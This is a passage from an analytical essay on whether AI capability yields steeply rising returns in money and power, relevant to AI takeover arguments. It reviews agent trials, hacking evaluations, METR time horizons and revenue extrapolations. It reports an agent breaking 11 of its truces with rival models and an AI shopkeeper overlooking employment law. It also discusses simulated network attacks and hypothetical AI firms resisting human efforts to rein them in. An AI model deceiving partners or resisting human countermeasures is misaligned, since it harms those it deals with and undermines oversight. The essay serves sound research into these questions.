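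In another version, the arena, several models run machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in September and finished with $10,530 on average, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. In July's games, Opus 5 made truces with its competitors and broke 11 of them. The arena comes closer to measuring control, because each model loses customers to rivals trying to take them. But the rivals are all AI systems, so it provides no comparison between AI and people who have AI advisers.

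AI agents have done worse at running real shops. Anthropic's *Project Vend* calls a small office vending business a good preliminary test of an AI system's ability to manage and acquire resources. Andon Labs has been running a more ambitious trial in San Francisco since April 2026, in which Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, manages a shop with human staff. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had just over $60,000 left of its initial $100,000. It had made about $20,000 in sales and spent about as much on the AI alone. Luna was charging $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the rent is $7,500 a month, nearly twice the average monthly sales.

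Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs prompted Luna to look for its own rules, and Luna then recommended dismissal. Luna has some power over its staff, but only because Andon Labs granted it. People at Andon Labs review such decisions and have stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment law.

The company's café in Stockholm isn't profitable either. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that the café's AI manager stopped ordering fresh food altogether because unsold pastries were going to waste in the summer. By November the display case was empty, and hungry customers were walking out.

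These losses don't support the sceptics' argument about long horizons. According to that argument, a very clever manager gains little because the distant future is unpredictable. But a manager doesn't need to predict the distant future to know that people won't pay double for a book or that a café needs food. The agents lacked abilities that an ordinary shopkeeper has, so we can learn hardly anything from the trials about what a shopkeeper of superhuman ability would earn. Many new shops also lose money in their first months, and nobody opened a second one nearby with the same budget and a human manager as a control.

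### Research without a supervisor

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that normally takes experts months. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer matches what a model was built for. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

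The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. But the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other gave up six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called its conclusion "a huge leap".

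Other AI systems had criticised the drafts for many of the same faults, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent all its money in just over two days, and its paper had much the same weaknesses.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The team also includes Kapoor and Narayanan, the two sceptics who predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, and it acknowledges that its views could have affected the design. It did record predictions from twelve collaborators beforehand, with a median probability of 30 per cent that the authors would at least weakly accept a paper. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get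 stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The trial measures research ability, but without a human comparison that ability is hard to compare with people's. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and nobody gave a human researcher six days. The result also fits poorly with the division between engineers and chief executives. Writing a paper is a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, because a reviewer can judge the paper as soon as it arrives, so AI should do well at it. The objection about Hamilton and Perelman fits better, since the agents were good at steps they could check at once and bad at choosing a direction. It is still unknown whether a better agent would gain much from choosing well.

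### From code to customers

The best evidence on output comes from software, because each stage of production leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each person who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The estimates below are for someone who adopted autocomplete, then an agent that works alongside the developer, and finally an agent that works alone.

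| Stage | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues say this is because people still have to review code and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's work and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, and at very high values the two are interchangeable.

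A worked case makes clear how low 0.25 is. Let *c* be the amount of code and *h* the amount of human effort at one stage, with both starting at 1 and having equal weight (a made-up assumption). The standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is then

output = (½*c*^(−3) + ½*h*^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code and people work as before, output rises by 21 per cent. With an infinite amount of code, it rises by 26 per cent. The first doubling therefore provides about four-fifths of the possible gain, and a superhuman programmer would add at most another 5 percentage points.

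A sceptic can call this a clear case of weak returns. A defender can answer that the bottleneck is human, so a firm with no people would avoid it. That would give the all-AI firm in the two-firm test an advantage even in short-term work, where Barak and Edelman had made the firms equal. But that firm might also ship more bad software if nobody checked the code.

Neither firm can do much about its customers. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, though not equally in every store, but total use of apps in their first three months has not increased. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use. Still, if customers' attention is the limit, a cleverer developer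 can only take it from competitors, and an all-AI firm would have to do the same.

### Hacking and the length of tasks

Hacking seems closer to control, since a successful attacker takes over someone else's computers. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated attack on a company's network. The institute estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16. In May a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, adds that the newer version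 also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

But the AI Security Institute says that its simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alerts. The trial therefore measures whether a model can carry out a long attack, but not whether it can keep control of anything once people notice and respond.

The evaluation organisation METR measures progress on long tasks by the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes in half its attempts. Length means the time a skilled person would need, so the system may finish much sooner. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version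 of Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

This again measures ability, and it concerns a different kind of length from the one in Barak and Edelman's argument. A programming task can take 16 hours and produce a result that anyone can check soon afterwards. A chief executive may approve a merger in ten minutes but not learn for ten years whether it was a mistake. Systems could keep doubling their time horizons without getting better at decisions like that.

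Being able to finish longer tasks also doesn't necessarily bring proportionally more money or power. Suppose one system can do eight-hour jobs and another can do sixteen-hour jobs. If a manager can split every long job in two, the second system earns no more than two copies of the first. But if some valuable job can't be split, the second system may earn a great deal that the first can't. The return on handling longer tasks therefore depends on which jobs exist and what people will pay for them.

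### A contest against prepared opponents

None of the trials so far has been a long contest for resources between an AI system and people who have AI tools, expect the contest and try to win it. The closest case was unplanned. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes an earlier vending machine, for which Andon Labs handled the hardware and software, that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked the AI into giving away all its stock. The reporters resisted the AI deliberately, as rivals and governments would resist a takeover, but the system was weak and they had nothing of their own to lose.

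The two-firm test could become such a contest if both firms started with the same money, the same AI engineers and time to study each other's methods, and then competed for the same customers. A single pair of firms would prove little, because luck has a large effect on results. Suppose luck typically moves a firm's annual growth by 40 percentage points, and an AI chief executive adds 10. Researchers would need about 250 firms of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in one year, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With ten years of results, they would need about 25 of each kind, if each year's luck is independent of the last. But an AI system would be badly out of date after running a firm for ten years, and replacing it halfway would mix the effect of better systems with the effect of more time.

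A simulated economy is more practical. Researchers could start hundreds of copies from the same position, have human teams with AI advisers compete against AI firms, and vary how much prices and demand change at random. Barak and Edelman should expect the AI firms' lead to shrink as the economy becomes less predictable and decisions take longer to pay off. A defender of the constant-slope version should expect more capable systems to win by more, and should state the margin beforehand.

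The test would measure control as well as profit only if its rules allowed resistance. Human teams could form alliances against an AI firm that grew too fast, ask a court to freeze its accounts or buy up the computers it needed, and the AI firm could try to stop them. If the strongest systems kept most of their gains after people began to resist, that would count in the defenders' favour. If the human teams could usually take those gains back, the systems would have been good at business without being much harder to overpower.

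## Extrapolating return curves beyond the human range

A contest like that would show how much an AI system gains at one level of ability. With results at several levels, researchers could draw a return curve and extend it to levels that no system has reached. But very different curves can fit the same human data.

### Three curves that agree about people

Let *x* be ability, with the best human at 1, and let *y* be some outcome such as wealth. The return curve might be a straight line, or it might flatten or steepen as ability rises.

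| Ability | Straight line: *y* = *x* | Flattening: *y* = 10(1 − e^(−*x*/10)) | Steepening: *y* = *x* + 0.05*x*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 1 (best human) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 9.9 | 6,300 |

At the level of the best human, the flattening and steepening curves are both within about 5 per cent of the straight line. At 50, the steepening curve is more than 600 times as high as the flattening one. (The choice of 50 is arbitrary, and so is the scale on which a machine would score it.)

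Luck makes the curves even harder to tell apart. Suppose people's abilities range evenly from 0 to 1, and luck typically moves a person's outcome by 0.5 in either direction. Researchers would need about 156,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bend in the flattening curve at the 5 per cent significance level. If they could study minds ranging evenly from 0 to 3, about 2,300 would be enough. For the steepening curve, they would need about 63,000 people, but fewer than 100 minds from the wider range.

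The most useful data would therefore come from just above the human range. Even if the curve clearly flattened among people, it could rise again beyond them. No sample of people, however large, could reveal the kind of jump at 10 that the threshold version implies.

The evidence that earnings flatten at the top of the ability scale is disputed. The sociologist Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues reported in 2023 that Swedish men's scores on the army's ability test rose with income up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. But they measured the average ability at each income, and a return curve needs the average income at each ability. Suppose 900 average people earn €30,000 a year, 100 clever people earn €50,000, and luck gives one person in a hundred from each group an extra €1 million. Nine of the ten millionaires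 will be of average ability, although being clever is worth €20,000 a year. The Swedish table in Barak and Edelman's essay has the same limitation, since it gives the average score in each occupation. The army's test also has only nine scores, so it can't distinguish the top few per cent of men from one another.

### Forecasts in a chaotic world

Where data run out, theory may give a reason to expect one shape rather than another. The best-known reason to expect flattening comes from chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in the starting measurements grows exponentially, so it doubles again and again at roughly regular intervals. If *e* is the starting error, *L* is the largest error that leaves a forecast useful and *d* is the doubling time, then the forecast stays useful for

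*d* × log₂(*L* / *e*)

Suppose errors in temperature double every two days, and a forecast is useless once it is 8 degrees out.

| Starting error (degrees) | Useful length of the forecast (days) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 10 |
| about 0.001 | 26 |
| about 0.000001 | 46 |

Each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by two days. Reducing the error a thousandfold adds about 20 days, and reducing it a millionfold adds about 40. Sotala describes the same limit in terms of data, saying that for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. Even with perfect measurements, a forecaster could have the wrong model or too little computing time.

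A logarithmic curve keeps rising slowly without limit, while the flattening curve in the first table has a ceiling of 10. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a ceiling on how far ahead weather can be forecast. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each finer round of measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first round added two days and the gain kept halving with each round after that, all the rounds together could never add more than four days.

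Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but points out that people may be far from them. In the example, forecasters with a starting error of 1 degree would be far short of the 46-day forecast, even though each extra day would be hard to gain.

People can also get round a limit on prediction by relying on it less. A farmer who can't forecast a drought can build a reservoir, and a driver corrects for each gust of wind without having predicted it. In Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the contrast is between an intelligent agent and a heap of uranium bricks, which won't push out a rod that someone has inserted to slow the reaction. An agent will look for a way past whatever is holding it back. Chaos therefore limits the power that comes from forecasting more tightly than it limits power in general. (A sceptic can answer that other people are agents too, and will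 push back.)

Sotala's account of human expertise gives another reason for caution about flat curves. Experts improve by practising with feedback, and some jobs provide little of it. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau, which sorts occupations by how well their experts perform. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters do the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, but parole officers assess a different person each time and never learn how the prisoners who stayed in prison would have behaved if released.

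Weather forecasters are on the good side of the list even though the weather is chaotic, so skill can help a lot with predicting a chaotic system over short periods. Stockbrokers and intelligence analysts work on questions that matter much more for gaining money and power. If experience barely helps them, perhaps nobody could do better, or perhaps nobody has had a proper chance to learn. An AI system could practise on decades of past cases, with the outcomes hidden until it had answered. If it still did no better than a beginner, that would be good evidence that there is little room to improve on these questions.

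### Headroom and contests

Grace's examples of headroom, such as forks and tic-tac-toe, belong to a longer classification of tasks. She doesn't draw curves for them, so the last column below is an inference from her descriptions.

| Type of task | Example | Likely curve above the human range |
|---|---|---|
| People are close to a known best performance | Solving a Rubik's cube reliably | Flat |
| People already get most of the value | Designing forks | Nearly flat |
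| Improvement soon becomes intractable | Long-range weather forecasts | Logarithmic, or flattening to a ceiling |
| Theory puts the best performance far above people | Possibly chess | Still rising |
| People use clumsy methods | Mental arithmetic | Steep at first |
| Twice as fast is twice as good | Work limited by thinking time | Straight until something else limits the work |
| A rival competes for the same prize | Prosecutors and defence lawyers | Steep near the rival's level, then flat |

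Most ways of gaining power combine several of these. Grace imagines a brief golden age of science in which progress is extremely fast in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, but not in others, such as medicine. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight of trials. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than people would still need just over eight years. If the thinking had taken eight years and the trials two, the same mind would finish in about two years, five times as fast as people. Thinking even faster would save almost no more time in either case.

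In contests, a small edge can be enough to win the whole prize. If one side has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, it will win a match of 101 rounds about 84 per cent of the time, and one of 1,001 rounds more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Becoming cleverer can't improve that side's chances much further, and its advantage disappears if the rival catches up. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, and trial results staying much the same.

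This makes the threshold version more plausible in one way, because contests do produce curves with a sudden rise. But the rise comes at the rival's level. If power came from beating individual people, the steep part of the curve would lie inside the human range, and slightly cleverer people would already have taken most of what there is to win. A defender who puts the steep part above Einstein's level needs a stronger rival, such as a government or all of humanity working together. That choice is sensible for a takeover and would help locate the threshold, which would then rise as people got better AI tools.

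### Returns that feed on themselves

A defender can argue that the curve would steepen for a system that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky calls this reinvestment and describes it with *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of further neutrons each neutron leads to. For an AI system, it would be the amount of further improvement each unit of improvement makes possible.

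With *k* at 0.9, one unit of improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on. The total after *n* rounds is 10(1 − 0.9^*n*), which is almost the same as the flattening curve in the first table. With *k* at 1.1, each improvement is larger than the last. After three rounds the two totals are 2.7 and 3.3, a gap that could be mistaken for noise. After fifty rounds they are 9.9 and about 1,160.

Yudkowsky sets out three scenarios without endorsing the numbers in them. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below one because most problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain, so an amount of work *w* returns log(*w*). If *w* is a million, the return is about 13.8 (natural log), and reinvesting it adds only about 0.00001 to the next return. Millions of copies of von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is just above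 one, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the work. In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is far above one and a single system pulls ahead of everyone.

Yudkowsky's evidence for the intelligence explosion comes from human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains didn't become exponentially harder to produce. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. He adds that people couldn't use their gains from farming, science and computers to make their brains bigger or faster, whereas an AI system might be able to use its gains to improve itself in this way.

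This curve describes how intelligence grows, but the range reply depends on how much power intelligence brings. Even if *k* is above one and an intelligence explosion makes the human range look narrow, that wouldn't by itself make the returns steep. On the flattening curve, a system that raised its ability from 1 to 100 would have only about ten times as much power as the best human.

Yudkowsky also uses the reactor to warn against extending a graph without understanding what produces it. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Anyone who had only the graph would have expected it to level off again after the next pull. But Fermi knew how *k* depended on the rod's position, and before the last pull he announced that the count would keep climbing.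 With *k* at only 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down.

Nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood neutrons. In 2013, Yudkowsky therefore proposed that each side write down its return curve and the mechanism behind it, so that historical observations could refute some of the candidates. He was defending the case for AI risk, and he asked for falsifiable curves twelve years before Barnett and colleagues complained about unfalsifiable stories. The proposal is good, but few people on either side have taken it up.

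### Revenue and the capability index

AI models might supply data above the human range. In many tasks they have gone from well below human level to above it within a few years, so researchers can measure outcomes throughout that range. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, could serve as the ability axis. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through a problem at length before answering.

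In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, reported that the leading AI developer's revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used revenue as one of three ways to predict when an AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They extended the curve to the revenue they guess a company with AI that capable would have.

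The tenfold rule looks like a steepening return curve and would be impressive evidence for defenders if it held, but it has the same weakness as the three curves at the start. If a developer now earns $40 billion a year, a curve that levels off at $4 trillion could have been almost identical to the rule so far.

| Points gained from now | Tenfold rule (billion dollars) | Levelling off (billion dollars) |
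|---|---|---|
| −15 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 15 | 400 | 370 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 45 | 40,000 | 3,600 |

At 14 points a year, the index would reach the last row in a little over three years. Under the rule, one company's revenue would then equal roughly a third of current world output. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect this. It says revenue may not be an exponential function of the index. Its median estimate of current revenue growth is fivefold to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years.

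Time is the most obvious confound. The index has risen along a straight line since late 2024, so anything that grew by a steady percentage over the same period would appear to grow exponentially with the index. The two leading companies have also grown at different rates. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Anthropic's rose ninefold in 2025 and then more than tripled in a single quarter. Under the rule, a 14-point rise in the index should multiply revenue by 8.6. If both companies kept close to the frontier, something besides capability must explain much of the difference.

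The index is imprecise. Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval for the model o1-mini runs from about 133 to 138. By the tenfold rule, a 5-point difference corresponds to a more than twofold difference in revenue.

Revenue also depends on how many customers a company has and what it charges them. A company that halved its price and sold three times as much would earn 50 per cent more with the same model. The AI Futures Project mentions the related problems that developers can change their profit margins and the share of their computers that serves customers. Adoption can rise for years because managers hear about a product from one another, though growth in adoption may be slowing now. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) cites an index by the payments company Ramp, in which the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only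 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1 per cent. The index doesn't measure how much each business spends, so existing customers could still be spending much more.

What customers pay for AI may differ from what they gain from it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, notes that firms' use of AI doesn't correlate with their revenue per employee. This makes the developer's sales a poor measure of what AI does for its users, though it doesn't prove that the tools are useless, because struggling firms may be the keenest to try them. According to Fortune, the economist Benjamin Moll thinks AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the technology industry to the whole economy. He says industry insiders made the same mistake in Germany's 2022 gas crisis.

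For a claim about AI takeover, the most important confound is that the money goes to the AI systems' owners. Grace expects the systems themselves to receive no wages, and so have nothing to spend, since they presumably don't need pay to do the work they were trained for. Her one exception is that a system writing advertisements could slip in material that slightly furthers its own aims, and so gain some influence without earning anything. The tenfold rule can't measure that influence, and at most it shows that better AI makes AI companies more powerful.

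### What to fix in advance

An extrapolation is a test only if it could turn out to be wrong. Its author therefore has to specify the scale of ability, the outcome, the family of curves and the result that would count as failure before seeing the new data. Otherwise either side could explain away a failed prediction by changing one of these afterwards, for instance by switching the outcome from profit to influence.

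A defender of the constant-slope version could fit a straight line to 10,000 people with abilities from 0 to 1, extend it to 3, and promise to give it up if systems at 3 averaged more than 5 per cent below it or 20 per cent above it. Their average would be about 10 per cent below the line if the flattening curve were true, and about 40 per cent above it if the steepening curve were true. With the same amount of luck as before, a hundred runs at 3 would probably be enough for this test.

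Passing this test would still be weak evidence about 50. Researchers could repeat it at 9 and 27, fitting a new line each time and stopping if the results began to climb steeply. A defender of the threshold version would have to name the step at which the jump should appear. The procedure is safe only if nothing drastic happens within a single step, and Fermi had better grounds for assuming this than anyone has with AI.

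The tenfold rule could become a test too. The AI Futures Project could count the rule as failed if the next 15 points, which would take about 13 months at the present pace, bring less than a fivefold increase in the leading developer's revenue. But that test would still mix the effect of capability with the effects of time and adoption. A developer could run a better one by randomly assigning new customers to models with different scores, charging them all the same price and comparing how much they buy. The customers would all start at the same time, so the difference would come from the models. A test of a claim about takeover would have to measure control over people who resist, rather than revenue.

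The AI Futures Project has been unusually open about such problems. The project admits in its August update that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while they chose. They also published whole probability distributions, which events could contradict, and by November an event seemed to have contradicted them. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

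The forecasters concluded that their model was wrong and began looking for the reason. The observation is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. But if it is right, the curve for research is bending upwards, and each point on the capability index now multiplies the speed of AI research by more than the point before. Extending that trend in a straight line gives December 2027 as the date when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If AI made no meaningful difference to research a year ago, the same method gives July 2027. Both dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development down, so testing them requires agreeing beforehand on what would count as a slowdown.
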